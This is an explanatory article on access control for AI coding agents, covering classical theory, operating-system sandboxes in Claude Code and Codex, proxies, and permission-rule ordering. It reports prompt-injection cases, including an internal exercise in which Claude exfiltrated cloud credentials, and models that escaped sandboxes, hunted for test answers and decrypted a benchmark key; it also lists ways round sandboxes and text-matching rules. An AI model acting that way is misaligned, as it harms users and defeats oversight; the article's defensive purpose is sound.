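# Sandboxes and access control lists for autonomous AI agents

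## How access control works, and what agents change

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may do what to which resource, such as who may read a file, write to a database or shut down a machine. Its theory comes from the shared computers of the 1960s and 1970s, which ran many people's programs side by side. Access control now also has to cover AI agents, which are language models that choose actions towards a goal and carry them out with tools. When an agent runs commands on a computer, it usually has every permission of the person who started it.

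Suppose a developer asks a coding agent on her laptop to fix a failing test and open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a change into shared code. Along the way, the agent asks to run the tests, install a package, run a command as administrator, delete rows in the production database (the one real customers depend on), push a branch to the shared repository, and edit the file that lists its own permissions. Running the tests and pushing a branch are part of the job. Installing the package may be too, depending on the package, but deleting production rows almost certainly isn't.

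### How a model's text becomes a command

A language model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. The harness provides file access, the command line, permission checks and the loop that links one action to the next.

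The harness first sends the model the developer's request and a description of the available tools. The model answers with a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Here, it might call the shell tool with the command that starts the test suite. The harness reads the call, applies any checks it has, starts the command, and adds the output to the model's next input. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes this cycle as repeating until the task is done. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides a task into gathering context, acting and verifying, but cautions that these phases blend together. The model therefore keeps receiving new text from files and error messages while it is already making changes.

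When the harness starts the command, the operating system normally runs it under the account of the developer who launched the harness. The command therefore has access to her files, saved credentials and network connection, and nothing marks it as the model's work rather than hers. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* defends this broad access, arguing that coding agents are of limited use without it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, warns that a harness does not isolate anything on its own. Isolation has to come from the environment where the commands run and the controls around it.

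### Three sources of harm

Harm can start with a careless or malicious user, who may ask an agent to get round an annoying check or run a destructive command the user does not understand. It can also start with the model. Anthropic reports that its models have, without being asked, escaped a sandbox (an execution environment whose limits are enforced from outside the program) to finish a task, searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and recognised a benchmark and decrypted its answer key. Anthropic does not expect better models to eliminate the problem, because they misread situations and make plain errors less often than weaker models but find more unexpected ways to reach a goal, including ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

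The remaining source is the outside attacker, who may attack the harness and its network like any other software, or may use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content the agent reads so that it follows them as if they came from its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in his CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring model to approve him, and the model follows the instruction. Databases once had a similar problem, in which data could be treated as commands, and engineers fixed it by making the database engine handle the two differently. David C doubts that the same fix will work for language models, because a model doesn't distinguish data from commands and only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far.

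Training lowers the success rate of attacks. Anthropic says that on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after a hundred adaptive attempts. Anthropic is reporting on its own model, and an attacker who can plant text in a public place can try more than once.

The sources can also overlap. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Most of it read like routine set-up work, but it also told the agent to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the user entered the instructions, a detector of suspicious content had nothing to find. According to Anthropic, the missing protections were egress control, which limits the network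 destinations a process can reach, and a boundary on the files the agent could read.

The developer's agent could ask to delete production rows for several reasons. She may have told it to clear out old test data without noticing that her configuration points at the live database. The model may have traced a failing test to one odd record and concluded that deleting the record would make the test pass. Or a package's documentation may contain a planted instruction. The request looks the same in each case, and a database that refuses deletions from the agent blocks it every time. The main argument for putting limits around the model, as well as improving the model, is that the limits work without anyone having to diagnose the cause.

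### The access matrix

The standard model of access control is a table of who may do what. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, began with the need to keep one user's malice or error from harming another, and observed that all the reasons for this apply just as strongly to programs. His model is a matrix A with a row for each subject (which he called a domain) and a column for each object that needs protection, such as a file or process. The entry A[i, j] is the set of rights, such as "read" or "write", that subject i has over object j. For the developer's laptop, the matrix might look like this:

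| | Project files | Package registry | Administrator account | Production database | Shared repository | Agent's permission file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | read, write, run | install | use | read, write, delete | push, merge | read, write |
| Agent as she starts it | read, write, run | install | use | read, write, delete | push, merge | read, write |
| Agent with only what the task needs | read, write, run | install from an approved list | none | none | push a new branch | read |

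Real systems seldom store the whole matrix, because most of its cells are empty. Instead, they store it by column or by row. Storing it by column gives each object a list of who may use it and how, called an access control list (ACL). Storing it by row gives each subject a list of the objects it may use and how. Each entry in a subject's list is a capability, which *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines as an unforgeable ticket that proves its presenter's right to the object it names. (Lampson's text attaches a column of the matrix to each domain, but by his own definition it has to be the row.) Both forms hold the same information, but they make different questions easy to answer. The database's ACL shows who can delete from it. A capability list shows everything the agent could touch, which the developer would want to know before leaving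 the agent to run overnight.

The system handles a request in two steps. Authentication establishes which principal is making the request, and therefore which row applies. A principal is whichever user, service or agent the system holds to be acting. Authorisation then reads the cell and decides whether to allow the request. On the developer's laptop, authentication works as designed but helps very little, because it identifies every one of the agent's requests as coming from the developer. The agent's own row has no effect until somebody gives the agent an identity or puts a check between it and the developer's account. Anthropic leaves open whether an agent should be a principal in its own right or an extension of its user that inherits the user's permissions, and suspects that the answer will be a blend.

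For agents, it helps to distinguish two kinds of rule. An asset ACL governs which files, databases, secrets or services an agent may touch, and how. It is the classical list, a column of the access matrix, and could let the agent read the production database but not delete from it. An action ACL governs which operations the agent may perform on any asset. For instance, a rule against all deletions removes that right from every cell in the agent's row. Vendors have their own names for these lists. Claude Code has permission rules, which Anthropic writes as a tool name followed by an optional pattern in brackets. Anthropic's engineers also use the term "tool permissions", and OpenAI uses "resource-side policy".

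The matrix must also cover changes to itself. In Lampson's version, a subject with "owner" rights over an object can add rights over that object to any row, and a subject with "control" over another subject can remove that subject's rights. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that to find out whether a user could ever reach a file, one must check whether the user has access now, whether the user can change the file's access list, whether the user can change who may change that list, and so on. By this reasoning, an agent that can write to its own permission file already has, in effect, every right the file can confer. Editing the file is privilege escalation, which means gaining permissions beyond those anyone granted. Even a one-line edit is therefore a high-risk command, as are commands that have irreversible effects or reach outside the task.

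### Design principles from 1975

Nobody knew how to build a large system without security flaws, so Saltzer and Schroeder drew on experience to set down eight principles that make flaws fewer and less serious. They offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. Under least privilege, now the best known, every program and user works with the fewest privileges the job requires. Their first reason for it was to limit the damage from accidents and errors. They also pointed out that it leaves investigators fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. The bottom row of the table is an attempt to apply least privilege to the developer's agent.

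Fail-safe defaults is the principle that a system should base its decisions on permission rather than exclusion. In present-day terms, it favours an allowlist, which names what an agent may do and refuses everything else, over a denylist, which names what it may not do and lets everything else through or hands it to further checks. A developer who leaves a necessary command off an allowlist soon finds out because the agent is refused, whereas a dangerous command missing from a denylist runs, and in normal use nobody notices. Agents strengthen the case for allowlists because they can produce the same effect in many different ways, and a denylist has to anticipate each of them. But agents also worsen a drawback of allowlists, which refuse some legitimate work and will refuse more of it when nobody can foresee the steps.

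Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, and a foolproof way of identifying where each request came from. Saltzer and Schroeder are therefore sceptical of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed in between. A check in the harness falls well short of this standard. When the agent asks to run the tests, the harness handles one tool call. But the test suite is a program, quite possibly one that the agent has just edited, and it can open files and network connections that never pass through the harness. Those accesses have to be controlled by the operating system, as in a sandbox, or by the resource being accessed, as with a database's own access list.

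Separation of privilege also applies to agents. It means requiring two keys, held by different parties, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to gain access. When a person must approve an agent's riskier actions, that approval is one of the keys.

### Leaks and confused deputies

An access matrix can be correct in every cell and still permit harm, because a program can leak data it is allowed to read. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to a service program that needs the data to do its work. The confinement problem is how to ensure that the program cannot pass the data to anyone but the customer. Lampson noted that a leak generally leaves no evidence, unlike a program's failure to do its job well, which shows in its results.

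Lampson's strictest solution was total isolation, under which the confined program cannot call any other program. He thought this impractical because even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can carry information. A looser rule, transitivity, lets the program call others if each is either trusted or also confined. Someone then has to find and block every channel through the trusted parts. Lampson listed storage that an outsider can read later; legitimate channels, such as the bill for the service, which can encode a few bits; and covert channels, which are not intended for communication, such as the program's effect on how fast the machine runs. Where blocking a covert channel is too burdensome, a customer who can tolerate some leakage may instead limit how much information it carries.

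The developer's agent is in the same position as the service program. It has to read the code and push a branch, and anything it has read may end up in the branch or in the text of the pull request, both of which are legitimate channels. The matrix can properly allow the agent to read a configuration file and to push to a shared repository, but an agent with both permissions can publish a password stored in that file.

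The other classical problem is a program that holds authority from more than one party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write files there. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because of the compiler's licence, and the billing information was lost. The compiler had authority from both its user and its licence, but it had no way to specify which to use for each file.

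Tymshare first added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy once counted fourteen logical operators in the rule for opening a file. He came to prefer capabilities. Instead of typing a file's name, the user gives the compiler a capability that both identifies the output file and authorises writing to it. A user with no right to the billing file has no such capability to give. Hardy's company sold an operating system built on this principle, so he was not a neutral judge, but his diagnosis has lasted.

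David C applies the confused deputy problem to language models, which he calls "inherently confusable" deputies, and argues that the classical remedy, capabilities, is no longer enough. Whoever wrote the compiler knew which write was for the user and which was for the statistics, and capabilities let the program act on that knowledge. A model receives its user's request and a stranger's documentation as one stretch of text, so it may use a valid capability on the stranger's behalf. Capabilities still limit what it can do for the stranger. David C therefore wants fixed, non-model safeguards on what the system can do. He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Applied strictly, the rule would take away an agent's right to push a branch as soon as it had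 read the documentation of an unfamiliar package, which few developers would tolerate for long.

### What agents change

This theory allowed for badly behaved programs, and Lampson's confinement rules cover an arbitrary program, which may try anything. But the people who set permissions could usually find out beforehand what a program was going to do. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, argue that agents change this. In conventional systems, developers fix the possible calls in code and keep the control logic apart from untrusted data. An agent chooses its steps at run time, based on text that mixes instructions with whatever it has observed. A payroll program with no call to delete records will not start deleting them because of something it reads, but an agent with a shell might.

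OpenAI gives the example of an agent that is processing invoices and finds that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse. An employee would recognise renewal as a new commitment and refer it to a manager. Conventional software would stop because renewal is outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewing would help it process the invoices, and pay. If the vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, every component will permit the payment even though nobody authorised the contract.

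Agents also make least privilege harder to define, because the permissions a job requires depend on the plan the agent picks. Zhou and Zhang formalize this. Let Π be the set of plans that achieve the goal well enough, A(π) the permissions that a plan π needs, and G the permissions available under the current grant. The agent should look for a plan π in Π such that A(π) ⊆ G, and propose a wider grant, a reduced outcome or a question to the user only if it finds none. For the failing test, one plan corrects the code and needs write access to the project, while another removes the odd record from production and needs the right to delete. An administrator who starts from the deletion plan and removes every permission it doesn't need will still leave the right to delete in place, because that plan cannot work without it.

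Zhou and Zhang add that an agent may properly use information that has no authority over it. For example, an agent can look up an approved recipient's address in a company directory, but following an instruction in a retrieved document to send a copy to someone else would go beyond the permission it was given. An action that the agent has queued can also take effect after the user has withdrawn permission for it.

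Engineers narrow the agent's row in five ways. Sandboxes limit, from outside the agent, what its processes can reach. Action ACLs limit the operations it may perform, and asset ACLs limit the files, databases, secrets and services it may touch. Signed identities give the agent its own row, and a user can delegate part of her authority to it under stated limits. Approval requires a person or another model to review individual actions before the agent takes them. Advocates of these controls disagree about whether anyone can write the rules in advance for a program that chooses its steps as it runs, whether checking actions one at a time is enough when the harm may come from their combination, and whether sufficiently capable agents can get around the limits.

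## Confining the process: operating-system sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

Engineers who put containment first would limit what an agent can do before they try to judge what it is doing, because any judgement, by a person or a model, will sometimes be wrong. Anthropic splits an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Training has steadily lowered the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as agents become more capable and people give them more access. The model that can screen Claude Code's actions catches about 83% of those that overstep what the user wanted, and a sandbox limits the damage the rest can do.

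In a February 2026 exercise by Anthropic, an emailed prompt led Claude to send out an employee's cloud credentials. The exercise shows how several safeguards can fail together. The model's own defences failed, and approval of each step might have failed too, because the employee already believed the task was routine. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have carried it out. That left only limits on file and network access, which work regardless of intent, and either could have stopped the theft on its own. All 25 runs used one prompt from one staged attack, so the high success rate is a poor guide to how often such attacks work in general, though containment is justified even if they work only sometimes.

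### Enforcement by the operating system

Checks in the harness don't cover the programs that a command starts. NVIDIA's AI Red Team notes in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* that attackers often use an approved tool to reach a restricted one.

The operating system is in a better position to enforce limits. To open a file or a network connection, a program has to make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A limit in the kernel therefore covers every program in the sandbox, however the program was started. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the boundary holds even if an approved command does more than its name suggests.

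On Linux, both Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, use a small program called bubblewrap, which starts a command inside namespaces. A namespace is a kernel feature that gives a process its own view of one part of the system, such as the folders, the running processes or the network. OpenAI's notes on its Linux helper program, *linux sandbox*, set out how Codex builds that view:

1. Bubblewrap mounts the whole file system as read-only.
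2. It mounts the project folder again on top, this time as writable.
3. It mounts a few protected folders inside the project as read-only once more. They include `.git`, which holds the version history, and `.codex`, which holds Codex's own settings.
4. If a protected folder doesn't exist yet, or its path runs through a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location), bubblewrap blocks the path so that the agent can't create the folder or redirect it.
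5. The command gets its own process namespace, which hides the developer's other programs. If the network is off, it also gets an empty network namespace with no route to the outside.

A later version of *linux sandbox* adds a separate user namespace, so any privileges the command holds inside the sandbox do not apply outside it.

Codex then blocks the command's network calls with a seccomp filter, which limits the system calls a process may make. It also turns on a kernel setting that stops a program from gaining privileges its parent did not have. This disables `sudo`, the usual way to run a command as administrator on Linux, even if the agent has the password.

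Linux also has Landlock, which lets an ordinary process give up access to parts of the file system for itself and any programs it starts. Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025) found that Codex used Landlock for files and seccomp for the network. OpenAI's later guide, *Permissions*, describes bubblewrap and seccomp as the main method and Landlock as a fallback for machines where bubblewrap's namespaces are unavailable.

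On a Mac, the harness confines the process with Seatbelt, a sandbox built into the operating system. The harness writes a profile of permitted operations, and the kernel refuses everything else. Vaughan (2026), in *Inside the Codex Sandbox*, explains that Codex turns the network off by leaving network permissions out of the profile. If the user has set up a network proxy, the profile allows outbound connections only to the proxy's ports on the same machine.

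### The network proxy

Turning the network on or off is too crude for many jobs. Installing a package, for instance, may need a connection to only one package registry. A proxy outside the sandbox can allow some connections and block others. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes this setup in Claude Code, where sandboxed commands reach the internet only through a local socket connected to the proxy. The proxy checks the requested hostname against a list of approved domains, then connects, refuses, or has Claude Code ask the user. Because the proxy runs outside the sandbox, a command inside cannot switch it off or edit its rules.

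OpenAI's proxy for Codex works similarly, and rules that deny a host override rules that allow it. By default, the proxy also blocks access to the developer's own machine and private networks, so a wildcard that allows access to the public web doesn't expose the company's internal services.

Claude Code's built-in proxy allows or blocks each connection based on the hostname that the command supplies, and does not decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that a command may therefore be able to hide its real destination, and that approving a broad domain such as github.com can allow data to be stolen. An organisation can instead use its own proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic. Even when the destination is accurate, an approved host may offer functions that nobody meant to approve, and files have left Anthropic's desktop product Claude Cowork this way.

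### Why each limit needs the other

If a sandbox limits files but not the network, an agent can send out whatever it can read. Without file limits, an agent can also get around network limits. For example, a command with no network access that can write anywhere in the developer's home folder could change her shell's start-up file, which runs the next time she opens a terminal. The agent's change would then run outside the sandbox, with the developer's permissions and full network access. Anthropic concludes that a sandbox has to restrict both files and the network to be effective.

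Exceptions can undo this protection in ways that are easy to miss. Docker, a widely used program for managing containers, receives commands through a special file called a socket. A developer may let the agent use that socket so it can start a test database, but Anthropic warns that this effectively gives the agent access to the whole machine. Docker runs outside the sandbox, so the agent can use it to do what the sandbox forbids. Hardy's compiler had the same weakness, because it too used authority that its user lacked.

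### Containers and virtual machines

An operating-system sandbox restricts commands that run on the user's own machine with the user's files and tools. Containers and virtual machines move the commands into a separate environment. An ordinary Linux container has its own files and processes but shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let a program escape the container. gVisor puts a second, smaller kernel between the container and the host to handle most system calls. A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, which runs on simulated hardware under a program called a hypervisor.

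Anthropic uses a different kind of isolation for each of three products. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with files that last only for the session. This poses little risk to the user, but the agent can't work on a project on her laptop. Claude Code uses the operating-system sandbox and relies partly on developers being able to read the commands it proposes. Claude Cowork is for office workers, most of whom can't read such commands, so Anthropic put it in a virtual machine. The user chooses a folder to share, and the agent can't see the rest of her files. She can make the folder read-only, writable, or writable with deletion forbidden.

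In the first version of Cowork, the harness and the code it executed both ran inside the virtual machine. Anthropic saw this as an advantage over Claude Code, whose harness sits outside the sandbox and decides whether to confine each command. A persuasive injected prompt or a tired user can lead that harness to run a command unconfined. In Cowork, no component could grant such an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the agent failed too and could not help the user find out why. Anthropic therefore moved the harness outside and left code execution inside. It considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still controls the files and network that the code can reach.

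Anthropic also moved local tool servers, the programs that connect the agent to other software on the computer, out of the virtual machine. These servers now have the same access as any other installed program, and administrators decide which ones to allow. A virtual machine around the agent's code does not protect against a tool server that runs outside it.

*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes that aim to combine strong isolation with the coding agents developers already use. They run every command from Claude Code, Codex or Pi in a separate Linux environment with access only to chosen folders and hosts. One prototype uses WebAssembly (a format for running programs in isolation), another uses Apple's containers, and the third uses the machine emulator QEMU.

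OpenAI defends its lighter approach, an operating-system sandbox, on practical grounds. *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes many developers' laptops as customized environments that their owners change at will. Rebuilding one inside a container takes work, and some tasks depend on tools that run only on the host. These are good reasons to offer an operating-system sandbox, but a separate kernel gives stronger isolation. NVIDIA recommends one where possible, because a sandbox on a shared kernel relies on that kernel having no exploitable flaws.

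### The Windows sandbox as an access control list

Windows has no built-in equivalent of Seatbelt or bubblewrap, and Codex at first had no sandbox there, so users had to approve nearly every command or let the agent run without restrictions. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen describes how OpenAI built a sandbox for it. The sandbox limits file access through Windows access control lists attached to the developer's own folders.

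The team first considered three features that Windows already had:

- AppContainer is a strong native sandbox, but it suits applications that know in advance what they will need. A coding agent starts shells, package managers, build tools and whatever else it decides on.
- Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with a fresh desktop. It isolates well, but Codex needs to work on the developer's actual files with her actual tools, and home editions of Windows don't include it.
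- Integrity levels mark processes and files as low, medium or high, and a process cannot write to a file above its own level. OpenAI could have run Codex at the low level and relabelled the project to match, but every other low-level process on the machine could then have written to the project too.

The team based its own design on security identifiers (SIDs), the labels Windows uses in permissions to identify users, groups and login sessions. Windows also accepts synthetic SIDs that belong to no real user. OpenAI created one called `sandbox-write` and gave it permission to write, execute and delete in the project folder and any other folder the user had made writable. It then explicitly denied that SID permission to write in `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` inside the project.

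Every Windows process carries a token that states its identity and privileges. Codex starts each command under a write-restricted token, which carries an additional list of SIDs, and Windows then makes two checks on every write. The process's ordinary user must have permission, and so must at least one SID on the list. Let *u* be the user, *R* the list, and *W(f)* the identities that the ACL of file *f* allows to write. Unless an entry explicitly denies access, the write succeeds only if

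*u* ∈ *W(f)* and *R* ∩ *W(f)* ≠ ∅.

In Codex, *R* contains `sandbox-write`, the SID of the current login session, and Everyone, the group that stands for all users. In OpenAI's first version, where commands still ran as the developer, some typical writes would turn out like this:

| File or folder | Check on the developer | Check on the list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source file in the project | passes | passes through `sandbox-write` | written |
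| Settings file in `.codex` | passes | fails because of the explicit denial | refused |
| Letter in her documents folder | passes | fails because no listed SID has permission | refused |
| Windows system file | fails | fails | refused |
| Shared folder that Everyone may write to | passes | passes through Everyone | written |

The developer can edit the settings file that controls the agent's permissions, but a command she starts through Codex cannot. The shared folder is a weak point because the rule lets the sandbox write to any folder that every user can already write to. Reads skip the second check, so the agent could still read whatever the developer could.

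Network access was harder to block because the team could not use Windows Firewall without administrator rights, which it wanted to avoid requesting. Instead, it set environment variables that sent common tools to a dead address, so Git and package installers failed when they tried to connect. Any program that ignored those variables could still connect. Wiesen calls the protection "advisory" and notes that harmless software would get past it too.

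Allowing administrator rights did not immediately solve the problem, because the firewall rule had to match only Codex and the processes it started. Windows cannot match a firewall rule to a SID on a token's restricted list, so the rule could not use `sandbox-write`. A rule for Codex's own program would not cover its Git or Python processes, and a rule for Python would also block the developer's other Python programs. A rule for her user account would block all her programs.

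The sandbox therefore needed its own user account. In the current version, setup requires administrator rights and creates two local accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`. The firewall blocks all outbound traffic from the offline account. The agent's commands now have their own row in the access matrix, so a control that sorts requests by user can distinguish them from the developer's.

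The new accounts caused new problems. Windows users can't normally read one another's profile folders, so setup has to give the sandbox accounts read access to the developer's folder and several system folders. Codex, running as the developer, also couldn't reliably start a restricted process as another user, so a separate program now starts under the sandbox account, restricts its own token and launches the command. Changing the file rules can still be slow because the permissions are stored on the developer's real folders. On a Mac, Codex can just generate a different profile. OpenAI keeps the earlier version, which has weaker network protection, as a fallback. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't run on native Windows, and Anthropic directs users to WSL2, the Linux environment within Windows.

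### Default settings

The two products have similar default limits, but they behave differently when a sandbox is missing or cannot enforce a rule.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox in use | from the start, in the default permission mode | after the user turns it on |
| Writes | project and temporary folders | working folder |
| Reads | almost everything the user can read | almost everything the user can read |
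| Network | off | no domain approved in advance, and a prompt for each new one |
| Protected settings | `.codex` folder | Claude Code's settings files |
| Limits that cannot be enforced | refuses to run the command | if the sandbox cannot start, gives a warning and runs commands without it |

The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex cover commands and the programs those commands start. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files use its permission rules instead, and Codex has separate controls for connected apps and for using a browser.

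OpenAI's *Sandbox* presents the boundary as a way to let the agent do routine work without stopping until it needs to go outside that boundary. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its own internal use. Fewer prompts are more convenient, and developers may read the remaining ones more carefully. But the figure counts prompts, not harmful actions, so it can't show how much sandboxing improved safety.

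NVIDIA considers three controls mandatory: blocking connections to arbitrary hosts, blocking writes outside the project, and blocking writes to the agent's configuration files wherever they are. It singles out configuration files because they can contain commands that the harness runs outside the sandbox. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code running code before the user had agreed to trust a folder. In the most direct case, the code came from the project's settings. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before reading those settings.

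The default limits of both products come close to NVIDIA's list, but NVIDIA is stricter about exceptions. It wants configuration files to be changed only by the user, by hand, with no option to approve an agent's edit. Claude Code may ask to retry a failed command outside the sandbox, where the operating system no longer protects those files, although an administrator can turn this off. NVIDIA also recommends asking the user again every time an action would break the isolation rules, whereas Claude Code keeps allowing a host once the user has approved it. This saves developers from repeatedly approving the package registry, but a mistaken approval stays in force until somebody removes it.

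For companies, NVIDIA proposes a tiered policy. Some files, such as shell start-up files, are off limits even if the user approves access. The agent can read and write freely within the project, except for configuration files. An allowlist permits specific exceptions, such as reading one key, and anything else needs approval each time. OpenAI applies a similar policy to its own staff. The settings in its *Running Codex safely* leave out the mode that disables the sandbox and require approval for unfamiliar domains.

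### Costs and replies

The most serious weakness in the defaults is how much the agent can read. OpenAI allows broad reads because compilers and build tools depend on libraries and configuration outside the project, and it accepts that the agent may also be able to read files containing passwords or keys. With the network off, a command cannot send their contents out directly. Users can also restrict reads: a Codex profile can deny access to the whole disk and then allow the project and a minimal set of system folders, and Claude Code can block the home folder and reopen only the project.

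Claude Code's default sandbox leaves cloud credential files readable, so network restrictions would have been the only barrier to an attack like the one in the February exercise. Contacting an unfamiliar domain would have triggered an approval prompt, but the employee answering it would have just been tricked into trusting the task. An organisation can avoid relying on the employee's decision by setting the list of allowed domains centrally and blocking all others. Making the credentials unreadable as well would be safer, because the attack would then have to defeat two separate limits.

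Setting up a sandbox also takes effort, especially on Linux. Users have to install bubblewrap, and Ubuntu 24.04 blocks the namespaces bubblewrap needs until someone adds a security profile. Some tools don't work inside a sandbox. Docker, for example, is incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic suggests running it outside. Each exception like this reduces what the sandbox covers.

A sandbox that fails to start can be worse than an obvious error, because users may think they are protected. GitLab uses Anthropic's open-source sandbox to run agents on its software development platform. It says that a job without the privileges the sandbox needs still runs, but unconfined and with only a warning in its log. From version 19.6, administrators can make such jobs fail instead. GitLab also cautions that it can't guarantee full isolation if a project's custom container image supplies its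 own copy of the sandbox program. Claude Code has a setting that stops it from starting without a sandbox. For an agent that runs unattended, not starting is the better default, because nobody is there to read a warning.

Virtual machines have another drawback, which Anthropic discovered when companies began evaluating Cowork. Many companies install security software on employees' computers to watch for suspicious programs. That software detects Cowork's virtual machine as a single process and can't inspect what happens inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that these don't replace live monitoring. A company that chooses a virtual machine for its stronger boundary may therefore be less able to notice when an agent misbehaves inside it.

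An agent can also do harm without breaking any of the sandbox's limits. In an example from OpenAI, an agent inserts malicious code into a package installed in the project folder. The developer's editor might automatically run that package outside the sandbox when she saves a file, and Git may not show the change because projects often configure it to ignore installed packages. OpenAI relies partly on training to prevent this.

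### The developer's six requests

On a Linux laptop with Codex's defaults, the agent can run any tests that don't need the network. It can't download a new package or push a branch, because the network is off, and it can't become administrator, because the kernel prevents it from raising its privileges. Its settings file is read-only. It can't commit its fix either, because Git records commits in the protected `.git` folder. Codex can ask the developer to approve any of these steps outside the sandbox, and she will have to approve at least the push.

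The sandbox also stops the agent from deleting production rows, but only because it blocks the connection to the database. If the developer opens that connection so the agent can look up one odd record, the kernel and the proxy have no rule that distinguishes a query from a deletion. NVIDIA argues that operating-system limits should make bans on particular commands redundant, except as a backup in case the sandbox is misconfigured. That is largely true of harm to the laptop, but the database is on another machine, and once the agent can reach it, a rule against deletion has to be enforced outside the sandbox.

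## Rules on actions, and commands an agent may never run

A rule on actions can let an agent query the production database but block deletions. A sandbox can't make this distinction because both requests go to the same host over the same connection.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to spend up to $100 at a time but tries to pay $500. A sandbox that permits connections to the payment service lets the payment through, because it checks the destination but not the amount. A program that reads the amount before the call runs can refuse the payment.

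Unlike a model's reasoning, which is free text, a tool call has a name and a set of arguments, so an ordinary program can check it against a rule and reach the same answer every time. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) add in *Progent* that everything an agent does to the outside world passes through a tool call. However, a program started by a tool call can act without making further calls, so rules on actions supplement a sandbox rather than replace it.

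The check also has to run outside the model. Anthropic says that Claude Code enforces its permission rules, whereas instructions in a prompt or project file only influence what the model tries to do. If the developer writes "never delete production rows" in her project's instructions, a deletion becomes less likely, but a deny rule for the database tool's delete function makes the harness block that call whatever the model has concluded. In *AgentCap*, Suresh and Gao (2026) argue that agents usually merge choosing an action with authorising it, two decisions that security systems keep separate. An injected instruction can then succeed by redirecting an agent that already has permission, without having to defeat an access check.

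### How the rules are evaluated

Claude Code has three kinds of rule. An allow rule lets a call run without a prompt, an ask rule makes Claude Code check with the user, and a deny rule blocks the call. The rule `Bash(npm test *)`, for instance, covers shell commands that begin with `npm test`. Claude Code looks at deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match settles the matter:

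```
decide(call):
    if a deny rule matches any part of the call:    refuse it
    if an ask rule matches any part of the call:    ask the user
    if allow rules cover every part of the call:    run it
    otherwise:                                      apply the default
```

The algorithm refers to parts because one line of shell can join several commands. One forbidden command blocks the whole line, while permission for one command doesn't extend to the others. The default depends on the user's chosen mode. In Manual mode, Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only commands and asks before running any other shell command.

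A deny rule overrides any allow rule, even a more specific one. If an administrator denies `aws *`, which covers every command for Amazon's cloud tool, no allow rule can restore `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files. Administrators can therefore trust a deny rule without searching other files for exceptions. To permit one such command, the administrator has to replace the broad denial with narrower ones.

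Docker's program for running agents uses a different order. According to its documentation, the program checks deny rules, then allow rules, then ask rules, so an allow rule overrides an ask rule that matches the same call.

Suppose the developer denies administrator commands, the database tool's delete function and any edit to the folder that holds the agent's permissions. She wants to be asked about package installations and `git push`. She allows the test command and, rather carelessly, every command that starts with `git`. With Docker's default mode, the two orders treat the agent's six requests as follows:

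| Request | Matching rules | Claude Code's order | Docker's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | allow | runs | runs |
| Install a package | ask | asks her | asks her |
| Run a command as administrator | deny | refuses | refuses |
| Delete production rows | deny | refuses | refuses |
| Push a branch | ask and allow | asks her | runs |
| Edit its own permission file | deny | refuses | refuses |

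The two orders give different results only for the push. Docker advises users to narrow or remove an allow rule wherever they want confirmation. With Claude Code's order, a developer who writes too broad an allow rule is still asked to confirm. If she turns on the sandbox, Claude Code drops the prompt from an ask rule that covers all shell commands, because the sandbox is meant to replace it, but keeps prompts for specific commands such as `git push`.

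Shell rules are weak mainly because they match text, and the same command can be written in many ways. Anthropic warns that a deny or ask rule covers the form Claude usually writes and is not a security boundary around the program. If the agent wrote its push in a form the ask rule missed, the developer's broad allow rule for `git` would let it run. Her rule against the database tool's delete function also does not stop a script that connects to the database directly.

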